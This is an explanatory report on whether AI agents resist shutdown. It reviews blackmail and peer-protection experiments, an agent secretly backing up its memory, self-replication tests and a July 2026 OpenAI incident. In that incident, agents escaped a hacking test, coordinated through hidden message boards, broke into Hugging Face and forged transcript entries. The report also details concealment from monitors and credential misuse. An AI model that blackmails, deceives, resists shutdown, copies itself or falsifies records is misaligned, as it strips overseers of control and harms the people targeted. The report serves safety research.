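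The experiment's main weakness is that it starts after the shutdown order arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would count as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues also note that they tested only goals given to the models in their instructions. A model that acquired its own goal in training might resist more. Even when an agent agreed to stop, that doesn't prove it would have stayed off.

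### Blackmail in a fictional company

In one of the best-known tests, reported by Anthropic in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could read its email. According to Fortune (2025), the model learned from the messages that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair if the company went ahead with the replacement.

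Aengus Lynch and colleagues then extended the work to other developers' models. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they tested 16 models, and that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked sensitive information to competitors, even when explicitly told not to. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use of Claude.

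The scenario was extremely artificial. The testers gave the model a secret about the person who was replacing it and prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. They also left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. Anthropic's safety report said Opus 4 generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself, but the testers had designed the scenario so that those means wouldn't work. The experiment therefore shows that the model could choose blackmail when it had no other way to avoid replacement. It doesn't measure how often a model would do so in an ordinary company, where an agent facing replacement would seldom have such leverage.

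*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) summarises a more specific objection that Google DeepMind made in March 2026. DeepMind's researchers found that earlier results of this kind came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without such language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The researchers added that businesses hardly ever write prompts like that.

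Stressing the goal may explain much of the behaviour, but apparently not all of it. In one version of the 2025 experiments, the testers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement would pursue the same aims, yet most of the models still resorted to blackmail.

Anthropic has since changed how it trains its models. According to its *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of trials, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has done so in the same test. The company thinks the behaviour came mostly from the initial training on text, and that later safety training failed to correct it because that training was mainly chat, with no examples of a model using tools.

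The experiments behind this change help show how far the new scores can be trusted. Training a model on good behaviour in scenarios very like the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Those examples were quite unlike the test, so the model had probably learned something more general than how to pass it. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. This fits the idea that models partly imitate the AI systems described in their training data.

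### Protecting another model

A model may also interfere with another model's shutdown. In spring 2026, researchers from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published tests of seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Kahn, each model worked for a fictional AI company, where it had to grade another model or manage the server that held the other model's weights. If it did the job honestly, the company would shut the other model down. The tested model could learn from files in its workspace how well the two had worked together.

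All seven models sometimes protected another model from shutdown. They gave failing models passing marks, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's weights to another server. Some graded dishonestly only when they thought nobody was watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%. The models did less to protect partners that had been uncooperative, but still protected them at times. Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly and refused the task, so the operator would at least know that something had gone wrong.

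Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of a partner model, compared with 1% when it didn't. A developer who tests each model alone could therefore miss resistance that appears when models work together.

This set-up was also artificial, since the company was invented and the researchers arranged for honest work to lead directly to a shutdown. But the prompts were less leading than those in the blackmail scenario. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that they neither mentioned protecting the other model nor stressed the importance of the task. Her team also ran the weight-copying tests in two programs that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights there too.

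The researchers don't know why the models did this. They suggest role-play, patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm, or a real preference for preservation. According to Rogelberg, they also raised the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity". A later replication with five of the models makes solidarity a less likely explanation, because the four models tested with a human colleague protected that person from dismissal about as much as they protected another AI. The replication also confirmed that models do more for partners they trust. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, so the headline figures may not be stable.

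### An agent that copied its memory

One simulation resembles an ordinary shutdown more closely. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the role of a personal agent with broad permissions and told it to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator asked it to wrap up its work, the agent first copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make more copies. When the operator told it to remove the public backup, it withdrew the request to readers but secretly made another copy, and wrote in its private reasoning that it would not disclose this.

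The copied files were the agent's notes, which can't run without a model. But someone could load them into a new agent and continue the old one's work even after the original process ended.

This is a single case from a search that Lynch and colleagues designed to find failures. They adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so another model may have done better only because they didn't find the situation that would make it fail. The case shows that a model from 2026 could read a clear instruction to accept shutdown and quietly work around it, but it can't show how often that would happen.

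### When a model knows it is being tested

In all of these experiments, the model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem called evaluation awareness. Sometimes this is clear from the model's answer or written reasoning. The model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, which is harder to detect.

Evaluation awareness weakens the alarming results because a model that suspects it is being tested may be playing along, and might not resist a shutdown it believes is real. In DeepMind's version of the maths test, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility in a third of its non-compliant runs that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. When the prompt told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied far more often, but it raised the same possibility in 89% of the runs where it didn't comply.

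The reassuring results have the opposite weakness, since a model may behave well because it thinks someone is checking. Anthropic met this problem with Haiku 4.5, and left the full results of the blackmail tests out of the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains that the model showed many clear signs of recognising all three types of scenario, and probably recognised others without saying so. The company therefore didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation. Yet Anthropic counts Haiku 4.5 as the first model in its run of perfect scores.

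To test whether this awareness changes behaviour, researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents "this is a test" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same period. According to Lynch and colleagues, its blackmail rate then rose from 0% to about 7%, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. The figure is only a rough guide, because interfering with a model's internals may disturb other things too. But it is far below the 96% recorded for Opus 4, so the newer model's restraint probably didn't come from awareness alone.

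A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a project that altered a model in a way Gemini objected to. It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It said it suspected a test in 12 runs, and it sabotaged 7 of those and 4 of the other 8. The sample is too small to show whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely.

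One remedy is to make tests look more like real use. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Before the stop order, the recorded developer sessions scored an average of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two sets of benchmark tasks scored above 0.9. With the stop order and the model's response included, the sessions' average rose to 0.79. The order seems to be a strong clue that the session is a test, perhaps because people rarely shut an agent down so formally in the middle of ordinary work.

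Even so, 0.79 is close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of real use, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The four models' compliance with every order in these sessions is therefore some of the best reassuring evidence available, although the tested models may have noticed clues that the judges missed.

### What developers reported in 2026

System cards from 2026 suggest that the problem is growing. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, although it did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found no new concerning alignment properties. But by September, in the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the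 change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

A low rate of misbehaviour can be hard to interpret, as it was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also from September. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little misbehaviour but more awareness of being tested. Apollo told the newsletter Transformer that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". The result is therefore not strong evidence of either safety or hidden scheming.

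Reading a model's written reasoning used to offer a partial check, because a plan to deceive testers might appear there. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also acknowledged that it would probably fail to catch Astra deliberately underperforming. It responded by monitoring all external use of Astra with tools, which took significant computing power.

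These assessments concern alignment in general, so a shutdown planner can't work out from them how often a model will resist shutdown. Anthropic uses "low" to describe the risk of catastrophic harm, so an agent that occasionally ignores an order to stop could still be rated low risk.

Records of real use avoid the problem of staged tests, but they contain few attempts at an emergency shutdown. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. Rogelberg reports that the centre found 698 cases, about four per thousand transcripts, in which a system acted against its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. The count covers many kinds of misconduct, most of which may not have involved an order to stop.

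## Which capabilities could interfere with a shutdown, and at which step?

Whether a model succeeds in resisting shutdown depends on its capabilities and where it is deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system: the system must be able to undermine human control, be inclined to do so, and be deployed where it has the opportunity.

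### Capability, inclination and opportunity

A model can have a dangerous skill and still hold back. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incidents in which agents exceeded their limits or tried to. In one, a Gemini model under test broke into three outside systems but stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real.

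A model can also try and fail. Bouke expresses the chance that an agent breaks its limits on a given occasion as the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that its environment lets it succeed. In one study he cites, agents tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in 3 (12%). In another, they tried in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. Someone who counted only successes would think the agents in the first study were better behaved, although they tried more often. Likewise, a developer who knows only that no agent has escaped a shutdown can't tell whether any tried and were stopped.

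Testing and real use are no longer clearly separate. Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents, the deletion of a live database in July 2025, happened in ordinary deployment. The others began in evaluations, training or internal tests, but 19 of those also had effects outside the limits their operators had set. In the best-known case, from the summer of 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a United Nations panel of 40 experts, said in the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

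Most of the evidence on individual capabilities is still weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rated strategic deception, persuasion and self-preservation "weakly plausible" and autonomous replication "speculative". These labels describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. Some gaps may be permanent, because a responsible researcher can't test whether a model could escape by letting it do so.

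### Noticing: concealment and false records

A shutdown can't begin until somebody notices a problem, so an agent that hides its activity may never be shut down. To hide, it has to know what its overseers watch, and then either act where they aren't looking or falsify the records they rely on.

The most thorough assessment of these capabilities comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

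That is reassuring only if the company has a reason to investigate. In one incident Bouke describes, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI detected this on 11 August, 54 days later. Nothing in Bouke's account suggests that the agent hid its activity. If a company can overlook a breach for that long, a model that deliberately concealed one could presumably keep it unnoticed for longer.

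Agents in real systems have also tried to hide misconduct, such as cheating an evaluator in the OpenAI case, according to the UN panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers responded to such breakouts by locking systems down, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do.

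### Deciding: persuasion, threats and dependence

Once somebody has noticed a problem, an agent could still influence the person who decides what to do about it. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of how models reason, sorts responses to a threatened shutdown into six types:

- accepting it
- arguing on business grounds that the model is worth keeping
- deceiving people, for example by faking a family emergency to distract the person in charge
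- reporting that person's misconduct to the board, company security or a spouse
- hinting at private information
- openly threatening to reveal it.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a definition of resistance that also covers pleading, playing on a user's guilt and asking the user to campaign against the shutdown. Not all of this is sabotage, since a model that argues against a shutdown may be right. But someone deciding in a hurry may struggle to tell an honest objection from a manipulative one.

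An agent needs a way to reach the decision-maker to persuade or threaten them, and a threat also needs leverage. The blackmail experiments gave models both, but the person threatened was fictional, so the experiments can't show whether a real person would give in. Models have also made threats outside experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes an early version of a leading chatbot telling a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". A chatbot that can only talk has little means of carrying out such a threat, but an agent with access to a company's email might be able to.

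There is some evidence that models are persuasive in general. Uuk and colleagues reviewed a randomised trial of persuasion and an experiment in which a model tried to steer people's decisions under time pressure. Models did better than the baselines in both, but the participants were cooperative and the settings were narrow. Neither study tested whether a model could talk an experienced manager out of an emergency shutdown.

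People's dependence on a model can delay the decision to shut it down, even if the model does nothing to resist. Some AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also warns that people who grow attached to AI systems may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. People also defer to AI systems in ordinary work. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a model's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. A manager who asks an AI assistant how serious an incident is could likewise accept a wrong answer.

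*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, someone has to judge at the time whether to respond, which gives an agent more opportunity to try to persuade them.

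### Ordering and executing: accounts, messages and controls

An agent that controlled a manager's account or the staff's communication channel could block or cancel a shutdown order. *Thought Branches* includes an example in which a model impersonates the chief executive to cancel a shutdown.

Agents have shown the underlying skill, getting into accounts and systems, outside simulations. In eight of Bouke's 22 incidents, an exposed or shared credential (a password or digital key) helped the agent gain access. None of the eight involved an attempt to intercept a stop order, so using the skill for that purpose remains a prediction outside staged scenarios.

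To interfere with the execution step, an agent has to change the mechanism that stops it. Models have done this in tests, but their permissions made it easy. An agent without access to the mechanism would have to break in first. METR found that agents in early 2026 could complete some software projects that take human experts days or weeks, especially when progress is easy to check, as it is when searching for security flaws. Late-2026 models may therefore be able to break into a poorly protected stopping mechanism, though no test has shown a model breaking into a well-protected one.

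A stopping mechanism can also fail when the agent is cooperating. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task during an evaluation, but the abort command didn't work because it was misconfigured. Bouke reports that the model tried to give up seven more times. An operator who saw only that the agent was still running might have mistaken this for resistance.

### Confirming: false reports of success

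An agent that reports its own successful shutdown is evidently still running, but the report could mislead an operator if it came from another agent, or if the agent had closed one process and kept a second running. How much skill this takes depends on how the operator checks the shutdown. A single false statement is enough if the operator accepts an agent's word, but if the operator checks power use or network traffic, the agent would have to falsify measurements it may have no access to.

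Models have made false statements about their own actions for some time. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o1 acted against its user's wishes to pursue its assigned goal. When researchers asked what it had done, it denied the action or gave another explanation in 99% of cases. That experiment used an old model in a designed setting, but METR found similar behaviour in more ordinary settings in 2026. Agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them.

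Falsely reporting that a shutdown has worked would be a small step beyond this. The nearest example, though, comes from a simulation, where Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly kept a backup of its memory after its operator told it to remove the public copy.

### Keeping off: copies and restarts

An agent could outlast a shutdown by leaving a working copy of itself somewhere else, which researchers call self-replication. It would need a set of model weights, the software that turns them into an agent, and a computer powerful enough to run them.

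In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested self-replication from start to finish. They instructed each agent to break into a vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. The older models mostly failed after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two.

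Capability and inclination need separate measurements because a model may refuse tasks it could complete. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs. It succeeded in 33% of the runs it attempted but only 15% of all runs. The lower rate offers little reassurance if rewording the request can get past refusals, as Air and colleagues found it sometimes did with the open-weight Qwen models.

Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, copied its own weights in 33% of attempts. In another trial, it spread from one machine to three others across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. It runs on a single chip that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent.

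The test was easy in several respects. Each server had one simple flaw and no other defences, and the agents knew which server to attack. Outside the test, an agent would have to find a vulnerable machine with the right chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. The Claude and GPT models also copied Qwen's weights, because they had no access to their own. To copy itself exactly, a frontier model would have to take its weights from its developer and find far more hardware. But a copy of Qwen with the same instructions might be able to continue Claude's work, and shutting down Claude would not stop it.

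These results make some earlier assessments out of date. Uuk and colleagues based their "speculative" rating on two conflicting studies from 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published three months before the test by Air and colleagues, described a large gap between laboratory demonstrations and the ability to survive shutdown attempts. That gap has narrowed for copying but may still be wide for survival, since METR concluded that agents could not have made a rogue deployment withstand a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. METR also expected sturdier rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

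There is less evidence that models are inclined to copy themselves. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But when researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, it tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% otherwise.

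An agent might also undo a shutdown simply because its job is to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test for this, in which an agent manages the load on a service while an automatic process keeps removing running copies. The agent may replace them as part of that job. A second agent could also undo the shutdown of the first. In seven of Bouke's incidents, agents communicated through channels nobody had intended for them, including a disused public wiki, so a developer can't assume that agents it runs separately have no contact.

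| Step | Threatening capability | What it requires | Where it has appeared | How far late-2026 models have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Concealment, false records | Knowing what overseers watch; a way to avoid or alter it | Real systems | Partly, and growing; in early 2026 not enough to hide a large operation from an active investigation |
| Decide | Persuasion and threats; users' dependence | Access to the decision-maker, and leverage for a threat; dependence needs no skill | Dependence in everyday use; blackmail over a shutdown in tests only | They can argue and threaten; the effect on a real shutdown decision is unknown |
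| Order | Misuse of accounts or messages | Credentials, or access to staff communications | Misuse of credentials in real systems; against a stop order, only predicted | Strong computer skills, untested against a real chain of command |
| Execute | Changes to the stopping mechanism | Permission to change it, or the skill to break in | Tests only | High if they have permission; uncertain against a well-protected mechanism |
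| Confirm | False reports of success | A trusting operator, or control of the evidence | Ordinary tasks in real systems; for a shutdown, a simulation | High for false statements; much lower for falsifying independent measurements |
| Keep off | Copies elsewhere; restarts by other agents | Weights, software and suitable computers, or a second agent with access | Tests only | Able to copy an open-weight model to weakly defended machines; survival against a determined search not shown |

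### Why capabilities matter more together

An agent that is good at breaking into systems but bad at hiding will probably have only a short time to act before someone stops it. Bouke's model allows a rough calculation of how much hiding adds. Suppose an agent keeps trying to copy itself out of its developer's systems and never gives up. On each attempt, it has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 19% chance that a monitor catches it and shuts it down. Its chance of eventually getting out is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Now suppose the agent improves:

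- With better computer skills, it succeeds on 4% of attempts. Its chance of getting out rises to 4/(4 + 19), about 17%.
- With better concealment instead, the monitor catches it on only 4% of attempts. The chance is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.
- With both, the chance is 4/(4 + 4), or 50%.

The same gain in computer skill raises an agent's chances by 12 percentage points if it hides badly and by 30 if it hides well. These figures are invented, and real chances would change as the agent learned and the defenders reacted, but the interaction between the two skills doesn't depend on these exact numbers.

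Concealment also gives an agent time. In tests by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At the pace of the three-continent trial, an agent could make more than 250 further copies in ten days, one after another, if it never ran out of suitable machines. A frontier developer should notice much sooner than a typical company. Somani and colleagues write that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

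The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that AI systems could not yet combine several capabilities over long periods, partly because agents reliably failed at longer tasks. METR's findings from the spring suggest that task length is no longer much of a limit, at least in software. Agents were still much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent, which they would need to turn a break-in into a lasting escape.

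A METR researcher tested this combination by spending weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have raised an alarm almost immediately. The models METR studied had to reason in readable text to do hard tasks, so they could not have kept their plans private as the researcher did. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which weakens this protection.

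## What did the July 2026 OpenAI incident show about stopping agents?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI then had to stop them, so the incident shows how the steps of a shutdown can go in practice. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

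The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

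OpenAI had reduced safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so the incident is limited evidence of how public products would behave. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times less frequent.

Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They all had access to Artifactory, a service for installing software, and discovered that they could leave each other messages in its folder names. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet through Artifactory, found login keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed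 online, and used these keys and previously unknown flaws to take over some of the company's servers and copy private data.

### Three warnings before the break-in

The first automated warning that OpenAI reported came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when a security tool detected something scanning the company's research network. Responders correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. But the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

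OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team had already noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Agents had been leaving each other notes since 12 May, when one asked for a file missing from its task.

The third warning came on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. This also wiped the message board, though that wasn't the purpose. The leaders handling the response didn't know about the board or realise why communication between agents mattered, even though the responders on 27 June had identified it.

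OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight UTC and had a new message board by the afternoon.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, at least, the monitoring and diagnosis worked, but staff made the wrong decision about how to respond. That decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, because agents often cheat on tests and a network scan looks less alarming when it comes from a hacking exercise. A clear threshold for responding could have spared staff that judgement, but Somani and colleagues had found that developers' safety frameworks lacked one. OpenAI began writing thresholds after the incident.

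### How the activity ended

The attack on Hugging Face ended without any deliberate action by OpenAI. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as its main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably killed the agents, because they saw no sign that so many were about to run out of their computing budgets together. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it.

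OpenAI didn't initially know who was behind the attack either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. It didn't learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

By then, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July they stole the key that Artifactory uses to approve administrators, and on 19 July they gained full control of a group of research computers. Their activity that day set off the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. The table shows the response from that alert onward.

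| Step | What happened | When (UTC) | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A security tool flagged unusual use of accounts | 19 July, 12:03 | None |
| Decide and order | Responders investigated and chose to stop ExploitGym | 19 July, before 17:37 | Up to 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Execute | Responders began stopping the active runs | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Confirm | Staff reported that everything using the research model's family was off, then found another version | 23 July, then 29 July | 4 days, then 10 days |
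| Keep off | OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs, then locked away the model's weights | 20 July, then by 23 July | 1 day, then 4 days |

The responders didn't connect the alert to Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its break-in.

Five and a half hours is a reasonable time for people to investigate an ambiguous alert, but the agents did a lot in that time. By 14:43 they had read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for part of the security tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI doesn't report that they used those credentials to interfere with the tool. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account.

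Stopping the runs also left much of the agents' work in place. Responders deleted that administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created, ended six programs the models had started, and disabled 311 parts of Artifactory that agents had used for messages. Another agent could have used any of the accounts to get back in.

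Confirming the shutdown took longest. The version of the model that OpenAI found on 29 July had little traffic, which may be why staff missed it. It is a real example of the uncatalogued copy that the Second Thoughts blog had imagined for GPT-4. OpenAI also writes that it stopped all training and inference related to the research model on 25 July. That is hard to reconcile with a complete shutdown by 23 July unless the two statements cover different things.

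OpenAI doesn't mention any agent that successfully resisted once responders began stopping the runs. This is consistent with METR's judgement in the spring that agents couldn't withstand a high-priority effort to shut them down. The problem was that OpenAI took more than three weeks after the first automated warning to begin such an effort.

### False entries in the records

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts (the records of their actions) to see how they got the flag. They put great effort into fooling this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one and they could have passed by just submitting the flag.

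One approach was to falsify the transcripts. At first, agents could only add false text before a command's real output. By 11 July they could hide the real output, and soon afterwards they could appear to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). In one, an agent seems to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST".

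All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the steps needed to set them up were still visible in the transcripts. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries but had apparently not succeeded by 13 July. The investigators can't rule out that they missed some false entries, because a better forgery would have been harder to find.

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Yet the investigators found false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both could be true if the monitors use other records, or if OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after the system had saved it, but neither account resolves the apparent conflict.

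An agent that controls its computer can put false entries into a log even if the log is stored where the agent can't edit it, because the log records what the computer reports. An operator who wants to confirm a shutdown therefore needs evidence from equipment the agent doesn't control.

The agents didn't seem to falsify their written reasoning, even though it often described the cheating openly. OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitor it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate with hindsight, but the reasoning evidently contained useful warnings that nobody used in time.

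### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI agreed on the questions with them, set the dates they could cover, and could remove non-public information from their report. It didn't pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. After they pointed this out, OpenAI provided a larger set, which they estimate covers a little over 90% of what agents did on the message board from 7 to 13 July.

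The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies from Sol, but aren't confident they would have caught any.

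The investigators stand by their conclusions but also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions. Their work is still the best check on OpenAI's account, though it relies on OpenAI's data and doesn't assess how OpenAI responded.

Forlini criticises OpenAI for leaving out the exact prompt it gave the agents. In Wijk and colleagues' summary of the prompt, an agent must use the intended flaw and would fail if it used another method. The full wording might show whether anyone had told the agents what to do if a task was impossible or if someone ordered them to stop.

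### Whether any agent tried to avoid being shut down

Neither account describes an agent resisting people's attempts to shut it down, but this is weak evidence that none did, because nobody seems to have looked. Wijk and colleagues searched the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including deceiving people and evading security checks, but not for shutdown resistance. The period they studied also ended six days before OpenAI began stopping the runs. The agents that disappeared on 12 July may have had no warning, and the investigators didn't examine how those transcripts ended. OpenAI doesn't describe how agents reacted on 19 July.

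Some of the agents' behaviour would have made a shutdown harder. They faked automated health checks that OpenAI's systems ran on them, and copied their notes to the message board in case their computers reset. These actions also helped the agents continue their tasks, so they aren't proof that the agents wanted to survive. When Hugging Face cut off access, the agents that the investigators quote responded mildly. One considered creating a new login key but decided to wait, another thought the server was overloaded, and a third told the others that its key no longer worked.

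Some agents volunteered to end their own runs or risk crashing. To learn how the scorer worked, the group needed agents to submit their answers early or run experiments that might crash them. Other agents recruited volunteers, mostly from those with little computing budget left. One volunteer tried to reset its own computer, and its transcript ends straight afterwards. Another still had a very large budget but agreed to end its run after others urged it to, and wrote in its reasoning, "Sacrifice rational." The investigators couldn't establish what happened next.

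These sacrifices were often small. Many volunteers had already concluded that their own tasks were lost, and some gave in only under pressure. One tried to postpone its experiment by two hours because it didn't want to waste its remaining budget. Even so, an agent that put its own continued running first would have refused. Bostrom had argued that a program with many copies loses little when one stops, so the sacrifices don't show that the agents would have accepted a shutdown of the whole group.

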